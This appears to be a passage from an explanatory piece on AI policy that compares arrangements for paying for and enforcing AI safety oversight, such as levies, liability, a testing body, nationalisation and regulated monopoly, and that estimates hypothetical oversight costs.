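| Arrangement | Who pays? | Who decides what counts as oversight? | What stops underspending? | What happens when a cheaper rival appears? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform duty | Each provider, and its customers if prices rise | Legislature or regulator | Inspections and fines | A covered rival must comply; an uncovered one can undercut |
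| Uniform levy | All covered providers and their customers | Whoever spends the levy | Compulsory payment to outside evaluators | The levy reaches its sales, but not free downloads |
| Hassabis's testing body | Mostly the AI companies | The body, at first in consultation with the companies | Nothing binding at first; later, a failed test blocks release | Its model must eventually pass to enter the US market |
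| Liability | Shareholders and insurers, then customers | The company, with courts judging afterwards | Fear of damages | It can undercut until a court or insurer makes it pay |
| Capital requirement | Investors, then customers | The regulator that rates the risk | A smaller reserve for safer models | It can undercut if it need not hold a reserve |
| Sanders's public fund | The companies, at the expense of all shareholders | Managers, subject to the commission's votes | The commission's votes | The companies lose sales, and the dividend falls |
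| Nationalisation | Taxpayers and users | A public agency and Congress | Public budgets and political scrutiny | Users may leave, but taxpayers can cover the loss |
| Regulated monopoly | Customers, through approved prices | The utility commission, usually on the company's proposal | Audits and ring-fenced accounts | The law must exclude it, or customers leave |

A levy does best on the first and third questions, because the money is compulsory and leaves the provider's control. Liability works better for dangers that no official has thought of, because the company has to worry about those too. The two would work together as long as paying the levy didn't protect a company from lawsuits. Neither does well on the second question. An evaluator paid from a levy can miss a dangerous fault as easily as one whose salary a utility commission has approved.

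Oversight is cheaper with a monopoly because there is only one company's work to check. In the example with two providers, oversight costs $2 billion a year, and a sheltered provider that served all 100 million customers with one model might need only half that. It would also have no domestic rival to beat to a release, an advantage a levy can't offer. But a generous allowed return could easily use up the saving. The hypothetical monopoly with a $100 billion rate base charged customers $2 billion a year more than its investors needed, on top of $1 billion for reviewers. A rival that did no oversight and earned only its cost of capital could undercut that monopoly by $3 billion a year, so the government would have to work harder to keep customers from leaving than if oversight were the only extra cost.
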